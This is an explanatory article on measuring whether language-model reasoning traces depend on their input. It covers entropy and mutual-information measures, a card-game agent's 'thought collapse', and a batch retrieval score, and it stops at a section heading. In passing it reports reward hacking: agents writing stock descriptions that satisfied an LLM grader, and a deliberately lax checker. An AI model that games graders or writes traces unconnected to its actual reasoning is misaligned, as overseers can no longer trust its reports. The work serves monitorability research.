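# Measuring how much a model's reasoning trace depends on its input

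## What it means for reasoning to depend on the input

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, often write out their reasoning before they answer a question or take an action. Researchers call this text a chain of thought or a reasoning trace. Models tend to do better on hard problems when they write a trace, and people read traces to find out how a model reached its answer. Both uses require the trace to address the question at hand, but a trace can be fluent and vary between attempts while consisting of text that would suit any other question equally well. Input dependence is the degree to which the distribution of traces changes when the input changes.

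The input is everything the model receives before it starts the trace, including the question, the instructions and any images. For an agent, a model that acts over several turns in an environment such as a game or website, the input also includes the history so far. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui et al., 2026), a study of how agents' reasoning degrades in training, counts every earlier observation, action and trace as input, and only the current turn's reasoning text as the trace. Under this broad definition, an agent's trace in a board game still depends on the input even if it only continues the previous turn's reasoning and ignores the new position on the board.

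### How a model produces a trace

A model generates text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the input and the tokens already written. In sampling, the software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats, so the same input can yield many different traces. The probability of a whole trace is the product of its tokens' probabilities (*Unveiling and Causalizing CoT*, 2025), and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. For example, a three-token trace with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2 has probability 1/16 and a base-2 log-probability of −4. One can also put the same trace after a different prompt and add up its token log-probabilities again.

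Many models also go through reinforcement learning from outcome rewards. The training program samples several complete attempts (rollouts) at a problem, scores each by its result alone, and adjusts the model so that the tokens in the better-scoring attempts become more probable. Wang, Gui and colleagues point out that such a sparse reward cannot distinguish reasoning driven by the input from a template that happened to succeed. The scoring rule may also accept wrong answers. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a math task whose checker accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer, so "−1" earned full reward on every problem.

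### Three links

The input can affect the trace, the trace can affect the answer, and the input can also affect the answer without going through the trace. Evidence about one of these links is easy to mistake for evidence about another.

When a teacher reads an essay, writes comments in the margin and gives a grade, the essay is the input, the comments are the trace and the grade is the answer. If the teacher picks the comments at random from a list of stock remarks, there is no link from input to trace. The grade can still depend on both the essay and the comments, because the teacher may deduct points for errors in the essay and one more if the remark is harsh. If the teacher instead settles on a grade while reading and only afterwards writes careful, specific comments, the essay shapes both the comments and the grade. But rewriting the comments would not change the grade, so there is no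 link from trace to answer. If the teacher writes the comments, returns the essay and grades a week later from the comments alone, there is no direct link from input to answer, and the essay affects the grade only through the comments.

Most research on whether traces can be trusted concerns how the answer depends on the input directly and on the trace. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, tested both links in GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model. When they replaced the numbers in its written steps with random digits, accuracy on grade-school word problems fell from 74.2 to 1.8 percent, but accuracy on the addition of long numbers barely changed (78.2 against 76.4 percent). Adding a misleading remark about the answer to the instructions, while keeping the written steps the same, cut accuracy on those additions to 22.8 percent. So the addition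 answers depended strongly on the input directly and very little on the trace, while the word-problem answers depended heavily on the trace.

*Correlation or Causation*, a follow-up by Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), found the same split in the larger GPT-4. When its steps were random, its addition accuracy barely changed (99.8 to 99.4 percent), but its multiplication accuracy fell from 81.6 to 4.0 percent. For DeepSeek-R1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, random steps reduced accuracy even on addition, from 99.6 to 27.8 percent. How strongly the answer depends on the steps therefore varies with both the model and the task.

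How much a model relies on its written steps also depends on its size, at least on some tasks. In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) had models track four letters through a series of swaps between boxes and write down the full arrangement after each swap. Xin then changed one written arrangement to a wrong but possible one. In the Qwen3 family, the final answer followed the altered step 16 to 18 percent of the time in models with 0.6 billion parameters and 97 to 100 percent of the time at 14 billion. Part of this rise reflects skill, since a model that cannot track the boxes cannot carry an error forward either. But reliance still rose with size among the capable models when Xin looked only at problems where the model's own steps had been correct up to the edit.

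None of these experiments examined the link from input to trace, and good results on the other two links don't guarantee it. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, call a model faithful if the input influences the answer only through the trace. They train the model on examples in which they have altered the trace, planted a misleading cue in the question or deleted the question altogether. On these examples they train only the answer tokens, aiming to preserve the link from input to trace. But a model that wrote the same text for every question and took its answer only from that text would satisfy their definition, even though it would be useless. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, require the trace to capture all the answer-relevant information in the prompt, and similarly acknowledge that uninformative outputs can trivially meet this requirement.

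### Entropy and mutual information

Information theory supplies the measures for the link from input to trace. Write X for the input and Z for the trace. (Bao and colleagues, like some others, use Z for the instruction and X for the trace.)

The entropy of the traces, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z), measures in bits how much they vary across all inputs. Four equally likely traces have an entropy of 2 bits, eight have 3 bits, and a single trace that always appears has 0 bits. Many papers use natural logarithms, which give the same quantity in nats. One bit is about 0.69 nats.

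Conditional entropy, H(Z|X), measures how much the reasoning trace Z varies when the input X is held fixed, averaged over inputs. It equals the average negative log-probability of a sampled trace given the prompt that produced it, so estimating it during training takes little compute.

Mutual information, I(X;Z), is the difference between the two. The 2022 paper *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels* describes it as the reduction in one variable's entropy once the other is known, and used it on the link from input to answer, to choose between wordings of a prompt. Applied to traces, it measures how much a reader who sees only the trace learns about which input produced it. Rearranged, the definition gives the identity on which Wang, Gui and colleagues build their analysis:

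H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X)

The total variety of a model's traces is the part that tracks the input plus the part that does not.

Mutual information is also an average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence D(p‖q) = Σ p(z) log₂ [p(z)/q(z)] measures how far a probability distribution p departs from another, q. It is zero only when the two are identical, and it generally changes if p and q are swapped. Here p is the distribution of traces the model writes for one input, q is the distribution of traces pooled across all inputs, and the average is taken over inputs. If every input yields the same distribution of traces, each divergence is zero and so is the mutual information.

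A small example shows how the quantities behave. A model receives one of four equally likely prompts. In case (a), it picks one of four templates at random, whatever the prompt. In case (b), it always writes the same trace for a given prompt, and each prompt has a different trace. In case (c), each prompt has two traces that it shares with no other prompt, and the model picks either with equal probability. In case (d), it writes the same trace for every prompt.

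| Case | Total entropy H(Z) | Conditional entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Four shared templates | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| (b) One distinct trace per prompt | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| (c) Two distinct traces per prompt | 3 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| (d) One trace for everything | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Using the KL divergence gives the same values in the last column. In (c), for instance, a trace has probability 1/2 under its own prompt and 1/8 in the pool. The ratio is 4, and its base-2 logarithm gives 2 bits.

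Total variety is 2 bits in both (a) and (b), even though the traces in (a) carry no information about the prompt and those in (b) identify it exactly. Conditional entropy distinguishes the two, but it can mislead because it is higher in (a). Someone who monitored it during training as a sign of healthy, exploratory reasoning would rank the model in (a) first, even though its traces don't depend on the prompt, followed by (c) and then (b).

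Traces can also depend partly on the prompt. If the model in case (b) instead writes shared boilerplate half the time and the prompt's own trace the other half, the total entropy is still 2 bits, but the mutual information is now 1 bit. Wang, Gui and colleagues prove more generally that if a common template replaces a fraction α of what the model writes for every prompt, at most a fraction 1 − α of the original mutual information remains.

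### Four combinations

Conditional entropy and mutual information can vary separately, so Wang, Gui and colleagues distinguish four regimes. Diverse reasoning, the regime they want, has high conditional entropy and high mutual information, as in (c). Compressed reasoning has low conditional entropy and high mutual information, so the trace fits the input but hardly varies between attempts, as in (b). In low-entropy collapse both are low, as in (d), and anyone reading a handful of outputs would notice it. Template collapse has high conditional entropy but low mutual information, as in (a), and the researchers report that it arises in training while entropy stays high.

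What counts as high or low mutual information depends on the entropy of the inputs, which it can never exceed. For four equally likely prompts, that limit is 2 bits. A batch of nearly identical problems will therefore produce a low figure even if the model's reasoning depends closely on the prompt. An agent partly determines which situations it meets, so its mutual information can fall because those situations have become more alike. Mutual information also doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning. Traces that only restated the prompt would score the full 2 bits, and so would invalid derivations that were distinct for each prompt.

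Conditional entropy reflects variety in phrasing as well as variety in thought. In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, Papamichalis and Ruane (2026) take the sentence "Wait, let me reconsider: the total is 12" and separate the choice to open with a connective, the choice of "Wait" over other connectives, and the choice of 12 over 7. They show that token entropy splits exactly into these components. In models trained heavily on mathematics or on the outputs of a reasoning model, connectives and formatting accounted for 26 to 41 percent of the most uncertain fifth of token positions. Some of this uncertainty is only about wording, but not all of it, because the connective a model samples can affect what comes after it. A model in the high-entropy half of the scheme may therefore be exploring different lines of argument or only different ways to begin a sentence.

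The same mathematics relates the link from input to trace to the other two links. If the answer draws on the input only through the trace, it cannot contain more information about the input than the trace does (the data processing inequality). So when a model writes the same templates for every question and still answers different questions correctly, its answers must draw on the input directly. Long addition in GPT-3.5 looks like a task on which traces could lose their content without much loss of accuracy. In the box-swap task, by contrast, the capable models Xin tested were at chance on problems of four or more swaps when they wrote no steps, so a trace that ignored the swaps would have lowered accuracy. The theorem as applied here covers only the visible text, and a model's internal states at the positions of the trace can retain information about the prompt that the words do not show.

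### Association and intervention

Entropy and mutual information describe which traces occur with which inputs. In an intervention, the experimenter changes one thing, holds the rest fixed and observes the effect.

The difference is large for the link from trace to answer, because the input influences both. Anwar and colleagues note that even for a fixed prompt, the trace and output can share information when the trace is only an after-the-fact explanation or quotes part of the output. Jia and colleagues write that whether the model uses its trace "cannot be read off transcripts alone". Testing this requires altering the trace and checking whether the answer changes.

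Association between input and trace is better evidence of dependence than association usually is. The model computes the trace from the input and random sampling, so when an experimenter supplies the prompts, no hidden third factor can make the two vary together. But association does not show which parts of the input the trace depends on. Suppose one word problem concerns apples and another concerns trains. Traces that mention apples in one case and trains in the other will have high mutual information with the prompts even if the numbers have no effect on them. Testing whether the numbers matter requires changing seven apples to nine, leaving every other word alone, and comparing the traces. A misleading hint needs the same kind of test. In Jia and colleagues' motivating example, adding a hint to the prompt changes the answer, while the trace stays nearly the same and never mentions the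 hint. That trace may well depend on the question, but it does not depend on the hint that decided the answer.

These tools can show that a model's reasoning hardly responds to its input, or to some part of it, but explaining why is harder. Training may have degraded the model's reasoning. The model may have found text that earns reward on any question, or it may get its answer directly from the prompt without using the trace. Low input dependence may also be harmless, because some tasks call for the same procedure on every input, just as a pilot reads the same checklist before every flight. All four cases can produce the same low mutual information, so distinguishing them requires evidence about the other two links, about how the model earned its reward, and about whether the task required different reasoning for different inputs.

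## A card-playing agent that repeats one thought for different cards

In *GTR*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, to play a card game. The model came to write the same reasoning trace, which they call a thought, and make the same move for different cards. They named this failure thought collapse and found it by reading the traces alongside the images that prompted them.

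### The game and its rewards

In the game, Points24, the agent sees four playing cards with an unfinished formula below them. At each step it writes a thought and then adds one number, operator or bracket to the formula. The agent aims to build a formula that uses every card once and equals 24, with jacks, queens and kings counting as 10. A solution can take more than ten steps, and some hands have no solution.

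A finished formula that equals 24 earns 10 points. The agent loses 1 point for a wrong formula, for failing to finish within 20 steps, or for an illegal move, such as using a number that is not on the cards. An illegal move also leaves the formula unchanged. Legal moves earn nothing until the end. The reward does not depend directly on the thought, so misreading the cards lowers the reward only through the agent's moves.

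The game and the training method come from *Fine-Tuning Large Vision-Language Models as Decision-Making Agents via Reinforcement Learning* (Zhai, Bai and colleagues, 2024). Their program treats a thought and the move after it as one decision, and the reward adjusts the probability of both. Because thoughts are much longer than moves, the program scales down their share of the update. A thought is rewarded or penalized only through the move that follows it. The method worked on simpler games but failed on Points24, where the success rate was 2.6 percent before reinforcement learning and at best 2.3 percent afterwards. Zhai and colleagues attributed most of the failures to misread cards or faulty reasoning.

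### What the agent wrote

Wei and colleagues started from LLaVA, an open vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. They first trained it to imitate worked examples from a solver, then ran 15,000 steps of reinforcement learning. In their main illustration, two checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) produce the thought "I should append '10' to the current formula" and play 10, although their cards and formulas differ.

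A habit of playing 10 is weak evidence on its own. Sixteen of the 52 cards in a deck count as 10, so more than three quarters of four-card hands contain one, and 10 is often a legal first move. A longer transcript in the same paper gives stronger evidence. The formula had reached "(10-" when the agent tried to add a 7. The move was illegal, so the agent faced the same image and formula at the next step, and it made illegal moves for the rest of the excerpt. Over seven steps it listed five different hands for this one image. All seven lists included a 7 or an 8, although the game rejected both, so neither card was available to play. Some of the equations were correct for the imagined cards, such as (10−7)×(2+6)=24.

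The agent copied the unfinished formula correctly at every step, so its thoughts still depended on part of the input, but no longer on the cards. The thoughts also varied even when the input stayed the same, so this transcript looks more like template collapse than low-entropy collapse.

The researchers saw something similar in ALFWorld, a simulated household in which the agent had to put a keychain in a safe. Early in the episode, the agent described a lamp beside a TV stand. Later it repeatedly wrote that the image gave no useful information, and it mostly chose the action "look". The researchers had removed ALFWorld's written descriptions of each scene because models relied on them and neglected the image.

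To check whether a larger model or longer training would fix the problem, they trained LLaVA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters for 30,000 steps, twice the original length. Both deteriorated in much the same way. The two are built on different language models, so the failure isn't specific to one language model, but 13 billion parameters is still small.

Thought collapse was rare in three simpler card and number games. Training on outcomes alone raised success from 59.5 to 90.5 percent in a game about moving along a number line, from 39.0 to 48.0 percent in EZPoints (a two-card version of Points24), and from 25.5 to 40.1 percent in blackjack. The researchers argue that rewards for actions give enough guidance when episodes are short and choices are few. That explanation is plausible, but the games also differ from Points24 in other ways, including the number of cards to read and how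 often the agent succeeds before training.

In Points24 itself, the agent solved only 3.0 percent of games before reinforcement learning and 2.5 percent after, so it had little skill to lose. It also hadn't found an easy way to collect reward. Under the published rules, an agent that entered "=" immediately would lose only 1 point per game, whatever the cards, while the trained agent lost 12.95 on average. A conventional image-recognition network trained on the same game never won and lost 1.12 points per game, about the same as entering "=" immediately would lose. This is evidence against calling the collapse reward hacking, at least in this game.

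### Correcting each thought

Wei and colleagues attribute the collapse to rewards that are assigned without evaluating the thought. Their remedy, guided thought reinforcement, uses a second model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, as a corrector. At every step the corrector receives the image, the formula and the agent's thought. It has to identify the four cards, compare them with the cards in the thought, and check whether the agent's planned formula is a solution and whether the chosen move leads to it. A small program supplies the possible solutions. If the thought is wrong, the corrector writes a replacement.

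The agent then learns to imitate the corrected thoughts token by token, while reinforcement learning continues to train its actions on the game's rewards. The training program stores all past corrections and keeps using them, because an agent trained only on the latest batch tended to forget earlier ones.

The agent succeeded 2.5 percent of the time when trained on outcomes alone, 11.0 percent when trained to imitate corrected thoughts without reinforcement learning, and 17.5 percent when trained with both. GPT-4o, which corrected the thoughts, succeeded 13.5 percent of the time when it played the game itself with the help of the solver program. The agent trained with both methods did better than its corrector, which suggests that it learned something from the rewards that it could not learn by imitation.

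The guidance had to continue throughout training. When the researchers gradually reduced the weight on imitation so that the agent would imitate first and explore later, it never made the same gains. They concluded from its outputs that relaxing the guidance may bring thought collapse back. The guidance also depended on the solver program. Without it, GPT-4o's corrections made little sense and the agent's success did not improve. The agent could still read the cards to some extent, but its reasoning was illogical and had little to do with its moves.

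Scoring the thoughts did not work either. When a vision-language model graded each thought with a number, the agent's returns rose somewhat but its success rate did not. The researchers argue that a number carries too little information and is easy to exploit. A card game allows a narrower reward, because the game software can check the agent's reading of the cards against the cards it dealt. In another 24-point game, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) deducts 1.5 points whenever the agent fails to recognize the cards. This penalty directly targets the link from input to trace and needs no corrector, but only the outcome reward applies to the rest of the reasoning.

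The remedy's success doesn't prove the diagnosis, because training on good thoughts could keep an agent's thoughts good whatever had made them worse. Wang, Gui and colleagues propose instead that the problem starts when all attempts at a prompt earn nearly the same reward.

### Newer agents

*GTR-Turbo* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, reports a repeat of the experiment on a stronger model, Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters. The model solved 22.0 percent of Points24 games after the initial imitation stage, but only 3.5 percent after 30,000 steps of training on outcomes alone. With GPT-4o's corrections it reached 44.5 percent. The drop is better evidence of harm than the LLaVA result, since this agent had a skill to lose. In the first study, only the runs with corrected thoughts cut hopeless games short, which was a confound. Here every method did so, and training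 on outcomes alone still failed.

*GTR-Turbo* also replaces GPT-4o with a teacher made by merging the agent's own earlier checkpoints. At each step, the program rewards the agent for keeping its thought close to what the merged model would write. The success rate rose to 53.5 percent. The merged model has no solver program and no knowledge of the cards beyond what the agent had already learned, so preventing the collapse does not require an outside expert. However, Wei and colleagues warn that such self-teaching can fail when the base model succeeds less than about 5 percent of the time, as LLaVA did.

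Outcome rewards don't always produce agents that neglect the image. In *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model with sparse rewards and moderate penalties for breaking the rules. Its success rate in EZPoints rose from 1.56 to 81.25 percent. They also tested the model with separate questions about images from four environments, such as the value of a card or the number of holes in a frozen lake. Its accuracy on these questions rose by up to about 11 percentage points, and its attention to the image increased slightly. A copy trained to imitate expert play did not improve on the questions.

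These findings are compatible with thought collapse. EZPoints has two cards and takes four moves, and it is one of the games in which Wei and colleagues rarely saw it. A model that answers a question about a card correctly can use the image, but its traces during play might still not depend on it. But the result rules out the simple explanation that outcome rewards always fail when an agent starts with almost no successes.

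Details of the training setup seem to matter a lot. Wang, Gui and colleagues also trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on images of FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into a hole. Its success rate peaked at 19.5 percent with ordinary training and at 79.0 percent when they updated the model only on prompts whose attempts differed enough in reward. Zhang and colleagues reached 78.13 percent on FrozenLake without that filter, using a different training algorithm.

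### Reading traces side by side

Reading traces is a good way to discover a failure nobody has defined yet. It can also show which part of the input the model ignores, as when the agent tracks the formula but invents the cards. But Wei and colleagues do not report how many traces were repeated or how often the model repeated itself before training. Without such counts, researchers cannot compare models by score or set a threshold for stopping a run. They also get no early warning, because a reader notices the pattern only once it is obvious, and by then success may already be falling.

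The corrector already had to check at every step whether the cards in the thought matched those in the image, and the share of matches would have measured dependence on the cards directly. The training program also computed the log-probability of every thought for the update, so a rough estimate of conditional entropy would have taken almost no extra computation.

Measuring entropy might well have detected this case, since the researchers describe a rapid loss of diversity. But they did not measure entropy, and their description doesn't distinguish variety across hands from variety for the same hand. Some variety for the same hand remained in the seven invented lists.

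Falling entropy can also be harmless. *VAGEN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that successful agents settled into standard phrasing as their entropy fell. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, a trained agent wrote that the player would move left and push the box left when the box was on the left. It used the same sentence with "right" when the box was on the right, so the phrasing was a template but the direction still depended on the input. In FrozenLake, however, agents wrote "The player will be at the position of the gift" for different layouts. The researchers regard this as reward hacking, because another language model was grading the agents' descriptions, so rewarding the thought does not guarantee that it depends on the input.

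Both follow-up projects tried to measure the problem. In *GTR-Turbo*, Wei and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate traces throughout training for factual correctness, logical rigor and coherence, and the ratings showed a clear collapse in the agent trained without the merged teacher. These ratings can be tracked over time, but they mix input dependence with quality, since an agent that reads the cards correctly and then gets the arithmetic wrong also scores lower.

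Wang, Zhang and colleagues built an automatic penalty for Sokoban. Their program counts the agent's sentences to find the most frequent ones, and it deducts 0.1 from the reward when a response matches one of them and describes the board with an F1 score below 0.7. F1 combines the share of the agent's statements that are true with the share of the relevant facts it mentions. A stock sentence that fits the board is not penalized. The method needs the true state of the game, and because it looks for repeated sentences, it could often have missed the collapsed Points24 agent, which invented new cards from one step to the next.

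## Scoring each trace against every prompt in the batch

In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues introduce a measure that compares the probability the model assigns to each trace after the prompt that produced it and after every other prompt in the same training batch. If a trace is about equally probable after all of them, it carries almost no information about which prompt the model received. The measure doesn't require repeated sentences or access to the true state of a game. An earlier version of the work, *Understanding Reasoning Collapse in Multi-Turn Agent Reinforcement Learning*, presents the comparison as a search problem in which the trace is the query and the program has to retrieve its source prompt from the batch.

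### The table of scores

Reinforcement learning already produces the traces. In each iteration, the training program samples G attempts at each of P prompts. In the main experiments P is 8 and G is 16, which gives 128 attempts. The program then places each trace after each prompt in turn and adds up the log-probabilities the model assigns to the trace's tokens. This step uses teacher forcing, which means the model processes finished text without generating any.

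The result is a table with one score for every pairing:

L(i,k,j) = log p(Z_ik | X_j)

Here Z_ik is the k-th trace sampled for prompt i, and X_j is any prompt in the batch. With one trace from each attempt, the table has 128 × 8 = 1,024 entries. Wang and colleagues write that the method needs no additional model or inference pass. That is true for the 128 entries that pair a trace with its own prompt, since training uses those log-probabilities anyway. For the other 896, the model must process a trace after a prompt that did not produce it. This is much faster than sampling, because the model can process all the tokens of a finished trace at once, but the time it takes grows with the number of prompts.

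Two numbers then describe each trace, where |Z| is its length in tokens:

matched = L(i,k,i) / |Z|

marginal = (1/|Z|) · log [ (1/P) · Σ_j exp L(i,k,j) ]

The matched score is the trace's log-probability per token given its true prompt. For the marginal score, the program averages the trace's probability over all P prompts, including the true one, and takes the logarithm of that average. The marginal score approximates how probable the trace would be if the prompt were drawn at random from the batch.

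Retrieval accuracy is the share of traces whose true prompt gets the highest score:

Acc = (1/PG) · Σ_i,k 1[ argmax_j L(i,k,j) = i ]

The bracket counts 1 when the best-scoring prompt is the true one and 0 otherwise. The mutual information estimate is the average gap between the two scores:

Î(X;Z) = (1/PG) · Σ_i,k (matched − marginal)

This follows from the definition of mutual information as the average of log [p(z|x)/p(z)], which can be written as the average of log p(z|x) − log p(z). The batch average approximates p(z), which nobody can compute exactly because that would require scoring the trace after every possible prompt.

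### An example with four prompts

Suppose a batch contains four Sokoban boards, and the model writes two traces for the first. In trace A, the box is two squares left of the target, and the plan is to go around it and push it right. Trace B contains only general advice about getting behind the box and pushing it toward the target. The scores below are invented, and they are natural logarithms for the whole trace, not divided by its length.

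| Trace | Board 1 (true) | Board 2 | Board 3 | Board 4 | Log of average probability | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −40 | −70 | −72 | −75 | −41.39 | 1.39 |
| B | −40 | −40.5 | −39.8 | −40.2 | −40.09 | 0.09 |

Both traces score −40 after their own prompt, so they contribute equally to an estimate of conditional entropy. They differ only in their scores after the other prompts. Trace A is about ten trillion times less probable after board 2 than after board 1, and the three wrong boards add almost nothing to the average, so the average probability is about a quarter of the probability after the true prompt. The log-probability after the true prompt is therefore higher than the log of the average by log 4, or about 1.39 nats (2 bits), which is the limit for four equally likely prompts.

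Trace B scores highest after board 3, so the program assigns it to the wrong prompt. Its score after its true prompt is only 0.09 nats above the batch average.

The program averages probabilities, not their logarithms, because averaging the logarithms would make the score too high. The mean of trace A's four log-probabilities is −64.25, and subtracting that from −40 would give more than 24 nats, far more information than identifying one of four boards can provide.

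The difference also measures how much reading a trace changes the probability a person would give to its true prompt. Someone who knew only that the four boards were equally likely would give board 1 a 25 percent chance. After reading trace B and applying the model's probabilities, they would raise that to 27.4 percent, and log (0.274/0.25) is 0.09. Trace A would raise it to almost 100 percent, and log (1/0.25) is 1.39. Because a probability cannot exceed 100 percent, the whole-trace score cannot exceed log P. The score can fall below zero for an individual trace when the text points away from its true prompt.

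If traces were independent of the prompt, retrieval accuracy would fall to chance, which is 1/P for a batch of P prompts. Chance is 12.5 percent for 8 prompts and 1.56 percent for 64. Knowing the chance level makes retrieval accuracy easy to interpret, but because that level depends on batch size, accuracies from batches of different sizes are not comparable.

### Other versions of the score

Wang and colleagues derive several more measures from the same table. One counts a trace as identified when its true prompt is among the k best-scoring prompts, where k is two, four or eight. Chance accuracy is k/P, so the top-eight measure is always 100 percent with eight prompts and is useful only in larger batches. Another measure is the whole-trace difference used in the example above. A per-token version divides this difference by the trace's length, so if trace A had 20 tokens, its 1.39 nats would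 become 0.07 nats per token. Dividing by length keeps the scale in line with per-token entropy, but it makes the score sensitive to how much the model writes.

The measures also cover different parts of an episode. Some use only the agent's first turn, when the prompt contains the instructions and the opening state. Others sample turns from the whole episode, so the "prompt" for each turn is everything the agent had seen and written up to that point.

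For monitoring, they prefer a smoothed version named MI-ZScore-EMA. Raw differences are hard to compare between early and late training, because the general level and spread of log-probabilities change as the model learns. The program therefore divides each difference by the standard deviation of the marginal scores, σ. A single small batch gives an erratic σ, so the program uses an exponential moving average, which mixes the previous value with the new one:

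σ_EMA(new) = 0.9 · σ_EMA(old) + 0.1 · σ_batch

score = average of (matched − marginal) / (σ_EMA + 0.001)

The small constant prevents division by a value close to zero. If the running value is 0.20 and an unusual batch has a spread of 0.40, the running value rises only to 0.22. A per-token difference of 0.05 then gives a score of about 0.23. Dividing by the batch's own spread would have given 0.12 and made input dependence appear to drop suddenly. The smoothing applies only to the divisor, so real changes in the difference still show immediately. The drawback is that the score is no longer in nats or capped at log P.

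The same table also gives entropy estimates for comparison. The negative of the average matched score estimates the conditional entropy H(Z|X), and the negative of the average marginal score estimates the total entropy H(Z). These estimates always satisfy H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X) because the program computes one term from the other two by subtraction, so the agreement is not evidence that any of the three is accurate. The paper's appendix warns against treating such scores as exact entropies or exact mutual information.

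### The training runs

Wang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-3B, an open language model with 3 billion parameters, for most of their experiments. They trained agents in seven environments:

- Sokoban, in which the agent can push boxes but not pull them, so one bad move can make a puzzle unsolvable
- FrozenLake, in which 2 percent of moves go astray and only reaching the goal earns a reward
- MetaMathQA, a set of maths problems that allows several attempts but halves the reward after each wrong one
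- Countdown, in which the agent combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target
- SearchQA, which requires repeated searches to answer a question
- WebShop, a simulated online shop in which the agent has to find a product that fits a description
- DeepCoder, a collection of programming problems with test cases

The researchers compared four reinforcement learning algorithms. PPO trains a second network to predict rewards, while GRPO compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same prompt. DAPO and Dr. GRPO are modified versions of GRPO. Training lasted up to 400 iterations, and they measured success on 512 separate prompts per environment. They repeated the comparison with Qwen models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a vision-language model.

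According to the paper, agents in every configuration drifted toward fluent reasoning that depended less on the input, but the harm to performance must have varied a lot. With PPO and no countermeasure, the 3-billion-parameter model's best success rate was 97.9 percent in Countdown, 92.6 percent in MetaMathQA, 67.0 percent in FrozenLake, and 12.9 percent in Sokoban. These peaks do not show how far each agent's success rate fell afterwards. But an agent that solves nearly all Countdown problems at its best has not been held back much by such reasoning up to that point. The paper's most detailed comparisons come from Sokoban, where there was far more room for reasoning to fail.

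### Mutual information falls before success does

Wang and colleagues plot success, retrieval accuracy and conditional entropy over training. Without a countermeasure, retrieval accuracy declined early while conditional entropy rose sharply and stayed high, and success fell only later. Six further plots, five of related mutual information measures and one of conditional entropy, support the same account, so the result does not depend on whether the program counts correct retrievals or averages log-probabilities. However, the five mutual information measures do not confirm the result independently, because they are all computed from the same table of scores.

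Of the three signals, only the drop in retrieval accuracy indicated trouble while success still held up. Wei and colleagues lacked this early warning when they diagnosed thought collapse by reading transcripts.

How useful the warning is depends on how long before the failure it appears and how often it is false. Wang and colleagues show that the warning precedes the failure but do not propose a value at which to stop a run. Their program instead ended training if reward variance stayed below a tenth of its initial level for five iterations in a row, or if the success rate stayed below 1 percent for five evaluations.

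The decline was also partial, at least while the agent was still performing well. In one set of Sokoban experiments, the unprotected agent's retrieval accuracy was 54 percent at the step where its success peaked. An agent trained only on the prompts whose attempts differed most in reward had 84 percent at its own peak. Chance with eight prompts is 12.5 percent, so many of the unprotected agent's traces could still be matched to their boards, even though its conditional entropy was much higher than the other agent's (2.76 against 1.64).

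### Correlation with success

Wang and colleagues compared how well the measures predicted success by computing Spearman correlations across training runs. A Spearman correlation compares the runs' ranking by a measure with their ranking by success. It is +1 if the two rankings match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. The best mutual information measure, a z-score computed from turns sampled across the whole episode, had a correlation of +0.39. The entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14.

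According to the paper's ICML 2026 abstract, mutual information correlates with final performance "far more strongly than entropy". The comparison is fair, but +0.39 is a moderate correlation. Squared, it corresponds to about 15 percent of the variation in the runs' success ranks, against 1 or 2 percent for entropy. The paper also argues that entropy correlates with performance in the wrong direction, but values this close to zero better fit the weaker conclusion that a run's entropy barely predicts how well the agent will do.

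The researchers varied three settings across the runs: a bonus for high entropy, a penalty for moving away from the original model, and a filter that drops prompts whose attempts all earned similar rewards. The bonus and the penalty mostly changed entropy and rarely led to both high mutual information and clearly better performance. The filter raised both mutual information and success. Some of the correlation between the two may therefore come from the filter's effect on both, and it could be weaker across runs that differ in other ways.

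Another table in the same paper gives reason for caution. It lists twelve Sokoban runs that differ in how the program selected prompts for updates, with retrieval accuracy measured at each run's most successful step. The run with the highest retrieval accuracy, 91 percent, had the lowest peak success, 16 percent. The most successful run solved 45 percent of puzzles and had the lowest retrieval accuracy, 36 percent. Across the twelve runs, the rank correlation between retrieval accuracy and peak success works out to about −0.16.

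A dozen runs of one model on one puzzle are too few to establish how input dependence relates to success, and measuring each run only at its peak leaves out whatever happened later. But the two extreme runs show that input dependence and success don't always go together. An agent can describe each board distinctly and still plan badly. An agent with a retrieval accuracy of 36 percent is still well above the 12.5 percent expected by chance with eight prompts, and it may need only a modest amount of board-specific text if it takes the rest directly from the prompt. Retrieval accuracy is more useful for detecting a change within a single run than for judging which of two runs produced the better agent.

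### Correct format, little content

Training programs often check whether a response has the required structure, since this takes almost no compute. In these experiments, the agent had to put its reasoning and its answer between separate tags and lost 0.1 points if it didn't. Wang and colleagues compared the share of valid responses with the other measures and found runs with near-perfect formatting and low mutual information. This can happen because the same tags are correct for every prompt, so an agent can learn to produce them without using the prompt.

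Trace length is another signal that is easy to measure. The researchers plotted it for eight training runs, several of them reproduced from other projects, and traces became shorter in all of them. They interpret this as a behavioral sign of template collapse. However, traces in Sokoban shortened both with and without the filter, although the filter largely preserved retrieval accuracy. Traces can also become shorter because an agent has learned to leave out unnecessary steps. Shorter traces may justify a closer look at a run, but they don't show whether the remaining text depends on the input.

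### Generic replies and recovered prompts

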